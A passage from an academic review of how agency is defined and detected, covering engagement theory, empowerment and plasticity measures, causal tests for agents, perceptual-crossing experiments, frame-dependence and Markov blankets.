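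A computer simulation of a simple robot makes the idea more definite. The robot has an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium" between its sensors and motors. For each combination of sensor and motor values that occurs, the medium records how the values were changing. If the robot comes near the same combination again, the record pushes the values to change in the same way. Records fade with time and grow stronger with use. A pattern of movement therefore survives only if it keeps bringing the robot back to the combinations that support it.

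One researcher applied the three conditions of the 2009 definition to this simulation and argued that certain structures in it qualify as autonomous individuals. These structures can also adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them stay viable. The researcher compared this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial swimming, one independent of the cell's metabolism and one dependent on it. Barandiaran and colleagues use the metabolism-dependent kind as their example of agency.

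The pattern is precarious because the programmer wrote a rule that makes records fade. That external origin can't disqualify the pattern, because a cell's enzymes also decay under laws of chemistry that the cell didn't write. The simulation supports the claim that self-maintenance is possible without metabolism, but it leaves open whether any animal's habits work this way. In the simulation, the individual is the pattern of behaviour rather than the robot, whose body would remain intact if every habit faded.

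### Empowerment and plasticity

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to measure the two directions of a coupling separately. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, treat an agent and its environment as two parties that take turns, one producing actions and the other observations. Empowerment is how much the actions can affect later observations, and plasticity is how much the observations affect later actions. For a given agent in a given environment, empowerment over a stretch of time is

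I(A → O) = sum over all steps i of I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the next observation, given the earlier observations. Plasticity swaps the roles of actions and observations. Abel and colleagues take the largest value over a range of possible agents or environments to find what an agent could do or undergo, not just what happens in one case.

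A fixed camera that only records has high plasticity if its stored images count as its actions, because what is in front of it determines what it stores. It has no empowerment, because storing an image doesn't change what it sees next. A clock that strikes every hour regardless of its surroundings has no plasticity. If it is perfectly regular, it also has no empowerment by this formula, even if it can hear its own chimes. Its strikes are completely predictable, so learning that it has struck reduces no uncertainty. Its empowerment would be above zero only if the calculation also considered other times at which it could have struck.

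Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is best thought of as an agent if and only if it has both empowerment and plasticity. By this criterion, neither the camera nor the clock would count as an agent.

They also prove a tradeoff between the two. Over any given period, the influences in both directions add up to the information shared by the records of actions and observations, which is limited because each record can hold only so much. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever has no effect on the light at one end of the row and controls it completely at the other.

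In a simplified version, the lever has two positions and the light is on or off. The mouse sets the lever, the light responds, and the cycle repeats. Because each side has two options, the two quantities can add up to at most one bit per step in the long run.

| How the light behaves | How the mouse sets the lever | Empowerment (bits per step) | Plasticity (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Always to match the last light | 0 | 1 |
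| Always matches the lever | At random | 1 | 0 |
| Matches the lever 3/4 of the time | Matches the last light 3/4 of the time | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Always matches the lever | Always matches the last light | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the next light is the same as the last one with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625, which leaves 0.954 bits of uncertainty about it. Knowing the lever's position as well reduces this to 0.811 bits. The difference, 0.143 bits, is the mouse's empowerment, and the same calculation gives its plasticity.

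The trade-off holds only when both quantities cover the same periods. An animal could spend the morning exploring, with high plasticity, and the afternoon using what it learned.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, study agents that maximise plasticity alone. In an environment with two states and two actions, their method settled on behaviour with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger one, the agent could enter a room where it could move freely or a room where every action sent it to a random place. It headed for the random room, where its actions could depend on more surprises. This preliminary work suggests that plasticity on its own has little to do with agency, since an agent that seeks plasticity may give up control over what happens to it.

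Requiring both quantities avoids that result but creates other problems. In the last row of the table, light and lever depend on each other completely, yet both scores are zero because nothing unpredictable happens. Abel and colleagues accept that plasticity must be zero in a fully deterministic environment. They suggest measuring how observations affect an agent's memory or beliefs rather than its actions, because even a deterministic world can look random to an agent that forgets.

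The "mirror" in the paper's title is a more serious problem for measuring interactional asymmetry. The mouse's empowerment is the light's plasticity, and the mouse's plasticity is the light's empowerment. If having both makes the mouse an agent, it makes the light one too. Abel and colleagues present this symmetry as a result, and it is useful for describing two people playing poker, because each player's influence is the other's responsiveness. But a quantity that treats both sides alike can't identify which side regulates the coupling. Empowerment and plasticity measure the coupling that any engaged system must have, but a system can have both without engaging in the sense Barandiaran and colleagues intend.

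### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example of something that fails this causal test is a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly. The rock stops the water, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

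Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side of it. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Its chances of getting the cheese are

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two results swap, and the mouse does better by choosing left, although the cheese hasn't moved. If the mouse switches after enough trials to learn about the change, it had been choosing right because of where that choice led. Changing the ice for a single trial without the mouse's knowledge wouldn't test this, because even a perfect agent can't adapt to a change it can't notice.

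This separates action from lucky behaviour better than observation alone does. Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices is based only on what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock as an agent. They describe their own definition as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets the stance.

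Whether a thermostat passes the test depends on what counts as the system. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone fails. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

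The test seems to give the same answer for a bacterium. Suppose a biologist reversed the link between its receptors and its flagella, so that it tumbled more as the sugar increased. A single cell would probably keep swimming the wrong way until it starved, though natural selection might correct the fault in its lineage. The lineage would then pass the test and the cell would fail it, yet Barandiaran and colleagues count the individual cell as a clear case of an agent. The two accounts would also disagree about a program that keeps learning to maximise a score set by its programmers, if the score made no difference to the program's own continuation. The program would pass the causal test but would not be an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' account.

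The causal test therefore detects whether the effects of a system's actions shape how it chooses them. This test comes closer to measuring regulation than empowerment does, because it can distinguish the mouse from the ice. But it doesn't test whether the outcome matters to the system, and a system can regulate its coupling through an inherited mechanism that it can't revise.

### Rules that change with use

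Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system transforms what it receives. They distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems react without memory. The output is the input, scaled up or down, plus noise.
- Class II systems have internal states, so the output also depends on past inputs, but the rule for transforming them stays fixed.
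- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

For Class III they write

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

where I is the input, R the response, T the rule that turns one into the other, and G the way the response changes the rule for next time. They propose that a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, but not that belonging to it is enough.

They simulated one example of each class. For Class I they used a simple thermostatic switch, and for Class II a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past voltage or current. Their Class III example was a memristor with added feedback that slowly adjusts its sensitivity and baseline, modelled on the way biological receptors adapt. They fed each one a regular wave and plotted its output against its input. The switch produced fixed lines that showed no effect of earlier inputs.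 The memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, a sign of memory. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted and changed shape because the way it responded to input was changing.

Hardly anyone would call the adaptive memristor an agent, so being in Class III is at most a precondition for agency. The line between the classes is also less firm than it looks in the plots. Kagan and colleagues place classical on/off thermostats in Class I but list "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes according to fixed equations, and someone could count that sensitivity as one more internal state, which would make the memristor a Class II system with a longer memory. The modeller had the same choice with the bird's wing angle, which could be treated as part of the system's state or as a condition on the coupling.

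### A more direct test

None of these measures shows whether a system's regulation of its coupling helps keep the system going, which the second part of the 2009 definition requires. An experimenter could test this by blocking the regulation while leaving the rest of the coupling alone. In *E. coli*, this would mean fixing how often the cell tumbles, so that it still swims and absorbs sugar but no longer tumbles less when the sugar increases. If these cells starve sooner in patchy surroundings than normal cells do, the regulation helps keep normal cells alive. This test resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method of scrambling a system's information and measuring the loss of viability, but it interferes with the response instead of the signal.

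The experiment would still not show that the regulation belongs to the cell as a whole. A reflex can save an animal's life while working independently of almost everything else in its body, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open. A second experiment could help by comparing how well-fed and starving cells respond to sugar in the same surroundings. If they respond differently, the cell's own condition is influencing how it swims. If they respond identically, the swimming may be useful to the cell without being something the cell does in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense.

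## How agency shows in interaction between two participants

When two people interact, each regulates the coupling between them, whereas only the bacterium regulates its coupling with sugar. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, extended the engagement view to interactions between people. They argued that such an interaction can develop dynamics of its own, which constrain both people although each remains an agent.

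### Stuck in a corridor

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and both step to the same side to get past. Both then correct by stepping to the other side, again at the same moment. Each matching step leaves them face to face with few other moves available, which makes another matching step more likely. Their efforts to end the encounter keep it going for a few seconds. It stops when one of them does something different, such as standing still and inviting the other to go first.

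De Jaegher and Di Paolo define a social interaction as a coupling that at least two autonomous agents regulate, so that it becomes a self-sustaining pattern while the agents remain autonomous. People at a crowded bus stop warm each other, but this isn't a social interaction because nobody regulates the exchange of heat. Dancing with a partner is a social interaction as long as both people take part. If one went limp and the other carried her around the floor, only one agent would be regulating the coupling.

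De Jaegher and Di Paolo use "sense-making" to mean how an organism deals with things according to what they mean for its own continuation, as when a bacterium treats sugar as food. Sense-making becomes participatory when two people coordinate it and arrive at meanings that neither would have reached alone. De Jaegher and Di Paolo give the example of a conversation over a video link with a short delay. One speaker praises a presentation, takes the silence that follows for disagreement, and adds that the presentation was good if you like that kind of work. Her colleague then gives a lukewarm reply, though he may have shared her first opinion. The delay and the speakers' reactions to it changed what they said, though neither intended the change.

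The interaction itself is not a third agent. De Jaegher and Froese (2009), in *On the Role of Social Interaction in Individual Agency*, say that only the participants have a perspective from which things matter. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, reach a similar conclusion about flocks of birds. A simulated flock forms when each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and stays near the centre. The flock exists only while the birds follow these rules, so it can't detect that it is starting to break up and then adjust to prevent it, as an adaptive system would. Neither can the corridor encounter. Stapleton and Froese consider insect colonies more plausible candidates for collective agency, partly because a colony's food supply and temperature affect what its members do.

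The condition of interactional asymmetry is also hard to apply when two people interact. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to regulate its coupling with its surroundings more than the surroundings do. In a conversation between equals, each person is part of the other's surroundings and regulates the coupling just as much, so taken literally, the condition implies that neither is acting. Their formal definition avoids this result because it only requires a system to modulate the coupling in a way that helps maintain the system. Two people can both do that, perhaps by taking turns. But then the requirement to regulate more than the surroundings do can't apply to the interaction as a whole.

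### Meeting by touch alone

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, investigated whether people can recognise another person from very little sensory information. The experiment and its variants are known as perceptual crossing. Ten pairs of participants sat blindfolded in separate rooms. Each person used a mouse to move a cursor left or right along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the cursor touched an object, a device pressed small pins against a finger of the person's other hand. Every object was four pixels wide and produced the same sensation.

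Participants could come across three things on the line:

- Their partner's cursor. When the two cursors met, both people felt it.
- A fixed object, which their partner couldn't feel.
- A lure, which stayed 50 pixels from the partner's cursor and so copied all its movements. When someone touched the lure, their partner felt nothing.

Participants were asked to click whenever they thought they had met their partner. They knew there was a moving object, but not that it copied their partner's movements. In *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, Lenay and Stewart (2012) sorted the clicks by what the participant had touched in the two seconds before each click.

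| What the person touched | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

The last column divides the share of clicks by the share of contacts. After any given contact, participants were no more likely to click if they had touched their partner than if they had touched the lure, so they couldn't tell the two apart. They still clicked on their partner almost three times as often as on the lure, because they met each other much more often than they met the lures.

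Lenay and Stewart explain this by how people explore an object they can only touch. People move across the object, reverse when the sensation changes, and cross it again. Two people who do this to each other keep meeting. Someone who finds the lure also reverses, but the partner, who has felt nothing, keeps searching and so moves the lure away. Mutual exploration is therefore an attractor, a state the pair tends to stay in once they reach it. Participants clicked when they had felt many contacts in a short time from something that didn't stay in one place. This was usually the partner, but if the partner was exploring something 50 pixels away, the lure would hover near the participant and prompt a click just as easily.

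If people had clicked at random after contacts, 52 per cent of their clicks would have been on the partner. If they had ruled out the fixed object perfectly but otherwise clicked at random, the figure would have been 52/(52 + 15), or 78 per cent. The actual figure was 66 per cent. Each person's own skill was in recognising when a contact came from the fixed object, which they did fairly well. The partner received more clicks than the lure entirely because people met the partner more often.

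Very simple systems can do much the same. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka, in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, used simulated evolution to produce controllers for the same task. As De Jaegher and Froese describe the results, the simulated participants stayed with each other rather than with the lures, for the same reason as the human ones. They found it harder to tell each other from fixed objects, because they had little sense of where they were. They solved this by using the length of each contact. When two of them cross in opposite directions, the contact lasts half as long as when one crosses a fixed object at the same speed, so the other seems narrower. This apparent width depends on both of them moving, and it leads them to stay together, which in turn maintains the effect.

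### Playing as a team

If participants can't tell their partner from a lure, they may be succeeding without recognising anyone. Lenay and Stewart therefore ran a second experiment, with 20 people, in which each kind of object made its own sound, such as a car horn or a bicycle bell. After two minutes, participants said which sound belonged to their partner. They were right 65 per cent of the time in the first session and 85 per cent in the fourth. Someone who could identify only the fixed object would have been right half the time by guessing between the partner and the lure.

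Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) point out in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* that a participant could solve this version by noticing which moving sound came up most often. The interaction would make that sound more frequent, but the participant could recognise it without attending to how the other person behaved.

In their own experiment, they went back to identical sensations and made the task cooperative. Seventeen pairs played as teams in a tournament, and partners were told to help each other. Each pair played 15 one-minute rounds, and each player could click only once per round. A correct click earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, but players learned their scores only after the study. The median player's clicks were 92 per cent correct.

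| What the player touched | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| Lure | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
| Fixed object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

This time, players were nearly twice as likely to click after contact with the partner as after contact with the lure, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But most of their accuracy still came from how often they met. Of the clicks that weren't on the fixed object, 91 per cent were on the partner, and this would have been 85 per cent if players couldn't tell partner from lure.

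Froese and colleagues credit the improvement to cooperation. That is plausible, but they compared their players with those in earlier studies, not with a second group playing the same game without the instruction to cooperate. They also placed the lure 150 units from the partner instead of 50 and allowed each player only one click. Either change might have helped.

To find out whether players cooperated, they measured how far the two took turns to move in the ten seconds before each click:

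turn-taking = 4 × C₁ × C₂ / T²

C₁ is the time during which only the first player moved, C₂ is the time during which only the second did, and T is the whole period. The result is 1 if each player moves alone for half the time, and 0 if either player never moves alone. In rounds where both players clicked correctly, the average before a click was 0.23, about what they would score if one moved alone for two seconds and the other for three. The average was 0.14 before correct clicks that the partner didn't match, and 0.11 before wrong clicks.

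After each round, players who had clicked rated how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). They felt it most clearly when recognition was mutual. The average rating was 3.11 when both had clicked correctly, 2.75 when only one had, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. When both clicked correctly, they most often did so within two seconds of each other, though neither could feel the other's click.

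A critic could explain these correlations by what each player does alone. A player who stops moving and still feels touches at the right moments has good evidence of a responsive partner. If both players carry out this test, they will take turns, become confident at about the same time and click together. The difference in ratings between mutual success and wrong clicks was also statistically significant only after Froese and colleagues excluded one unusual player, who clicked correctly all 11 times, nine of them in rounds of mutual success, but reported each time having no experience of the partner at all.

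### A baby and a mobile

Two-month-old babies already respond to being part of an interaction. In an experiment that Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen published in 1985, babies of that age and their mothers saw each other over a live video link. When the researchers replaced the picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the session, the babies became distressed or withdrew. The recorded mother was as expressive as before, but she no longer responded to what her baby was doing.

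A baby can also interact with something that has no agency. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have studied learning by tying a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking makes the mobile move. Babies soon kick more. Aliza Sloan, Nancy Aaron Jones and Scott Kelso used this method with babies aged three to four months in *Meaning from Movement and Stillness* (2023). They used motion capture to record both the baby and the mobile, and compared periods with and without the connection. They looked for sudden increases in the baby's movement and for changes in how closely the foot and mobile moved together.

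In some babies the change was abrupt, and Sloan and colleagues interpret it as the moment when the baby discovers that it is making the mobile move. In their explanation, a chance kick moves the mobile, the movement excites the baby, and the baby kicks again. Past a certain point this feedback makes the connection obvious, and the baby goes from kicking by accident to kicking on purpose. The baby can also learn about its influence by lying still, because the mobile then stops.

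Sloan and colleagues describe this as the emergence of agency. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that the baby discovers one thing it can do. A three-month-old already feeds and looks around, so by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition it was an agent before anyone tied its foot to the mobile. The sudden increase in kicking also doesn't show where the discovery takes place. Feedback between baby and mobile could produce it, but so could a baby who worked out the connection at a particular moment and then enjoyed using it. Sloan and colleagues can reply that the baby only gets the evidence by moving and pausing while the mobile responds. That seems right, but it makes the coupling necessary for the discovery without making the mobile part of the baby's agency.

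### Whether interaction enables agency or constitutes it

Something enables a process if it helps bring the process about, and constitutes it if it is part of the process. A working telephone line enables two people to talk, while their remarks constitute the conversation. In *Interaction and social cognition*, Michael and Overgaard (2012) argue that interaction only plays an enabling role in perceptual crossing. It is scaffolding that simplifies each participant's task, and each participant then makes an individual judgement.

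*The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* (Overgaard and Michael, 2015) extends this criticism. Most psychologists who study how we understand other people think that we apply a kind of theory of how minds work, or imagine ourselves in the other person's position. Overgaard and Michael argue that the rival proposals about interaction are implausible, compatible with these accounts, or not really about interaction. For perceptual crossing, a defender of the usual accounts could say that the interaction determines what a participant feels, and that something in the participant's head turns that feeling into a judgement. Even the attractor results from each person's own habit of reversing after a contact.

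Defenders of the interactive account can reply that neither habit explains the result by itself. The lure moves exactly as the partner does, and the participant explores both in the same way, yet the partner accounts for more than three times as many contacts because the partner responds to the participant. An explanation that mentions only the participant's abilities therefore misses why participants did so well. This is a good reply to anyone who would study people only in isolation. But critics can include both people's habits and their effects on each other, and then the two sides agree about everything that happened on the line.

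The role of interaction is still in dispute. If we are explaining how two people find each other, their interaction is part of what we are explaining, much as remarks are part of a conversation. If we are explaining one person's experience of someone else's presence, the case for counting interaction as part of it is weaker. In the team experiment, wrong clicks had an average rating of 2.89, close to "almost clear experience", although the player had clicked on something other than the partner. So people can have much of the experience without the mutual contact that is supposed to constitute it. Froese and colleagues claim only that interaction can *sometimes* partly constitute social cognition, which allows for such cases. But this also makes the claim hard to test, because the ratings would show the same pattern if interaction only helped to cause social cognition.

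These experiments all began with people who could already act, so agency needs a separate argument. De Jaegher and Froese offer one by listing ways interaction might change what an individual can do. For example, a baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and an adult hands it over. After many such exchanges, the baby may start reaching as a way of asking, and may later point. Some acts can't be completed alone. A person holding out a present hasn't given it until someone else takes it.

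These examples show that other people greatly extend what someone can do, but not that being an agent consists in interacting with others. Someone who offers a present has acted even if the other person refuses it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition of social interaction also requires at least two autonomous agents, so some agency must exist before the interaction, even if interaction later transforms it. De Jaegher and Froese allow that someone might, with immense effort, build a machine with human-level agency and no social life. If that is possible, interaction is a normal route to human agency but not part of what human agency is.

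Perceptual crossing shows that movement alone can be poor evidence of agency. People who watch a film of moving shapes see only movement, whereas a participant on the line can touch something and find out whether it responds. An outsider could also find this out without taking part, by checking a recording of both cursors and both lures to see which ones reversed after a contact. But responsiveness isn't enough to establish agency. Di Paolo and colleagues' simulated participants respond to touch well enough to find each other, but they have nothing to maintain and no norms of their own. De Jaegher and Froese accept that such systems aren't agents in the engagement theorist's sense.

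Researchers could replace the human partner in the team game with a program of this kind without telling the players. Some players in Froese and colleagues' study already believed that the lure was a computer-controlled agent they had to avoid. If players clicked on a responsive program as readily as on a person, and reported its presence as clearly, the game would be detecting responsiveness, whether or not an agent produced it.

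## Whether engagement can be identified without an observer

Engagement theorists want facts about a system to settle whether it is an agent, but anyone applying their conditions has to choose a boundary, a time span or a set of variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires its own choice before anyone can tell whether a system meets it, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

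### Four choices

To ask whether something is an agent, an observer has to say where it ends and its surroundings begin. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. If the person is using the stick to feel their way across a dark room, it works like a longer arm, but if they are checking whether it is straight, it is one of the things they perceive. Similarly, a researcher studying a program that learns through a neural network can count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers. The best way for the agent to act can depend on that choice.

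When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, it seems better to say that the wall does nothing than that it performs the action of falling, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, does seem to be the source of its movement. Abel and colleagues turn to a more rigorous way to find the source of an action, Kenton and colleagues' causal test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The result depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, so a modeller may find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.

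An observer can attribute a goal to almost any system. They can say that a broken thermostat, which always sets the room to 20 degrees, wants the room to be at 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to roll downhill. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to work out a system's rewards from its behaviour, face the same difficulty. If the reward is always zero, every course of action earns the same total, so anything the system does is optimal. This reward function fits all behaviour, much as McGregor and colleagues' "doom" environment does. Researchers can exclude it by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, but they can't get that principle from the behaviour itself.

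Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what an observer counts as a change. Suppose a program follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each input. An observer could call it adaptive because its output changes when its input does, or not adaptive because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or prove their conclusion formally, though they expect researchers could do both.

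### Needing a frame and needing an observer

Velocity also depends on a frame, although Abel and colleagues don't make this comparison. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving relative to the train. Nobody can say how fast she is going without specifying a frame, but both answers would be true even if nobody were watching. Some facts, such as whether the train hits the one ahead, are the same in both frames.

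So a property can need a frame without existing only for an observer. The four examples support the conclusion that "is it an agent?" is an incomplete question, but they don't show that the answer is up to whoever asks it. The comparison is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a velocity between frames, and Abel and colleagues offer none for agency.

The separate claims are also weaker than the conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite results about the source of action in *some* cases, and their claim about adaptation covers many systems, not all. In other cases, every plausible frame could give the same answer. Perhaps no plausible frame makes a rock an agent, in which case the choice of frame would not affect what we should say about rocks. It is also odd to call the choice arbitrary while asking, as Abel and colleagues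 do, which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that one such principle might be how well a frame helps to predict or explain. If that principle is a good one, some frames are better than others.

The example about adaptation may not involve a frame at all. The program's output varies with its input, while its rule stays the same. Both are facts about the program, and they seem to conflict only because "adaptive" can mean two things. Di Paolo defines adaptivity more precisely, by tying it to the limits of a system's viability. Someone who adopts his definition no longer has to choose between the two meanings, but still has to find out where those limits are.

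### Whether self-production picks out one boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues wrote in 2009 and hadn't seen this argument, so any reply on their behalf has to extend what they said about cells. They would presumably say that the system's own activity produces the boundary and the observer only has to find it. The person's body repairs the hand, and the hand would decay without the body. Neither is true of the stick. By this standard, the stick is outside the body however the person uses it.

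Barandiaran and colleagues hold that habits, like living bodies, can sustain themselves. A blind person's practised way of walking depends on a cane, and the habit keeps the cane in use and in repair. The cane may therefore belong to the habit even though it doesn't belong to the body. We can use self-production to determine what belongs to each system, but someone still has to specify which system they are asking about.

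Viruses are a biological example. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a virus isn't autonomous, because on its own it can't regenerate everything it needs to continue, but that it can take part in agent-like processes together with the cell it infects. These claims are compatible because the first is about the virus alone and the second is about the virus and the cell together.

López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a claim about closure is always relative to a target. In their proposed test, an investigator first specifies what they want to explain, over what period and at what scale, and where the boundary might be. They then distinguish lasting structures from the faster processes those structures guide, and draw a graph of which ones produce or repair which others. Next, they interrupt a structure, check whether the result matches the graph, and see whether the system restores what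 it lost without outside help. Finally, they repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries and time spans.

This procedure starts with the choice of a boundary, but the results can show that the choice was bad. Someone who drew a line through the middle of a bacterium would find that each half relied on the other for repairs. A line around the whole cell would be a much better choice, although the cell would still need food from outside.

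### Markov blankets

Statistics might seem to offer a way to find boundaries without relying on a biologist's judgement. A Markov blanket for a group of variables is a set of other variables that screens the group off from everything else. Once you know the values of the variables in the blanket, no others tell you anything more about the group. In a causal graph without loops, one can find the blanket by a simple rule:

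blanket = direct causes + direct effects + other direct causes of those effects

A simple model of a swimming bacterium can cover a period too short for the cell's movement to change how much sugar is around it. In this model, sugar affects the receptor, the receptor affects a signal inside the cell, and the signal and the thickness of the surrounding liquid both affect how far the cell travels. The signal's Markov blanket consists of the receptor, the distance travelled and the thickness of the liquid. The thickness is included because it affects what the distance indicates about the signal. A cell that covers little distance in thin liquid has probably been tumbling, but in thick liquid it may have been running.

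This blanket includes a property of the liquid outside, so it isn't the cell's membrane. The blanket also depends on which variables the modeller chose. If the modeller leaves out the receptor, the sugar becomes a direct cause of the signal and joins the blanket.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to describe the boundaries of living things. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that this confuses two uses of the term, as a tool for drawing inferences within a model and as a real boundary between an organism and the world. They argued that the mathematics supports only the first use, and that the second needs further assumptions about what the model's variables correspond to. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly argue that a cell makes and repairs its membrane, whereas a Markov blanket is a statistical structure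 defined relative to a model and can't explain why the cell has a boundary. They would use blankets only to describe a system that biologists have already identified by its closure.

A Markov blanket depends on which variables the modeller chooses, but once they are chosen, it is a fact about the bacterium whether the receptor screens off the cell's internal signal from the sugar outside. Velocity is similar, since it is a fact about an object once someone has chosen a reference frame. However, we can't use blankets to identify agents, because the same rule would also give the sugar a blanket.

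### Whether precariousness picks out one set of goals

Someone who considers only inputs and outputs can't exclude the zero reward function without adding a principle. Precariousness provides one, because starving and feeding are not equally good for a bacterium. A rock doesn't need to roll downhill to continue existing, and the broken thermostat would last just as long if the room were at 15 degrees. A small robot could copy a bacterium's movements exactly, and the same reward functions would fit both, but only the bacterium would need the sugar.

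This answers the claim that *any* goal will do, but it doesn't single out one set of goals. Suppose a hungry cell can either rest or search for food. If it rests, it is certain to survive the next hour but has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving ten hours. If it searches, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the hour and a 60 per cent chance of surviving all ten. Which choice is better depends on the period considered, and the cell's precariousness doesn't determine which period matters.

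An engagement theorist could try to determine the right period from the cell's own mechanisms, which respond to some trends and ignore others. But if the cell's responses set the standard, it is hard to say that the cell ever responds to the wrong trend. It is also unclear whether a bacterium's division counts as a success by the standard of survival, because it isn't obvious whether the original cell has survived twice over or ceased to exist.

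These choices affect what is best for the cell, but not whether anything is good or bad for it. Rolling downhill is neither good nor bad for the rock, whatever time span we choose.

### Essential or ascribed

The psychologist McGann, in *Situated Agency* (2014), asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something that observers ascribe to them. His answer falls between the two. He agrees with Barandiaran and colleagues that a self-producing system distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer. But he thinks the norms that guide a person's actions are partly outside that person.

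McGann draws on the psychologist Roger Barker, whose team began recording everyday life in a small American town in the 1940s. They found they could predict some aspects of children's behaviour better by knowing whether a child was in a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game than by knowing the child's tendencies. McGann also mentions a tailor, whose success depends on the fabric, the tools and current fashions as well as on what the tailor intends.

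Someone at a committee meeting may have several aims of their own, a role to perform and rules to follow, and some of these may conflict. Observers with different interests will pick out different influences, so McGann doubts there will often be a single complete description of what the person is doing. He argues that the attribution is still not arbitrary, because the norms that apply limit which descriptions make sense. An observer may have to spend a long time with the person to find a good description, and may end up rejecting the person's own account.

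This answer was published more than ten years before Abel and colleagues' paper, but it addresses the same inference, that the choice between descriptions is arbitrary because many are possible. It also brings McGann closer to Dennett than McGann suggests. Dennett held that several imperfect descriptions could all capture a real pattern, whereas McGann associates him with the view that agency is a distinction of convenience.

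McGann's position raises a difficulty for the engagement view. The normativity condition requires that the norms be the child's own, which is less clear if they belong to the arithmetic class. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to be adopted from other people. This covers a child who would be embarrassed to shout out in class, but perhaps not one who sits quietly only because there is nothing else to do.

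### Whether biological agency can be tested

All of this assumes that agency is worth identifying. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that it is not, except in human beings and possibly some other animals with complex nervous systems. They mainly criticise the claim that all organisms pursue goals and determine themselves in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They say this idea has no research programme and produces no testable predictions.

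One of their examples is wound healing. Someone who says that a body heals because it is an agent with the goal of healing can't predict when a wound will fail to heal. Biologists learn more by studying the molecules that trigger clotting, inflammation and cell growth. Behaviour doesn't reveal the goal either. If a stem cell dies instead of developing into a specialised cell, an observer could just as easily say that its goal was to die.

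DiFrisco and Gawne think natural selection gives biologists a better standard. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon afterwards, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. To find out whether the behaviour is adaptive, biologists have to count offspring rather than judge what seems good for the male.

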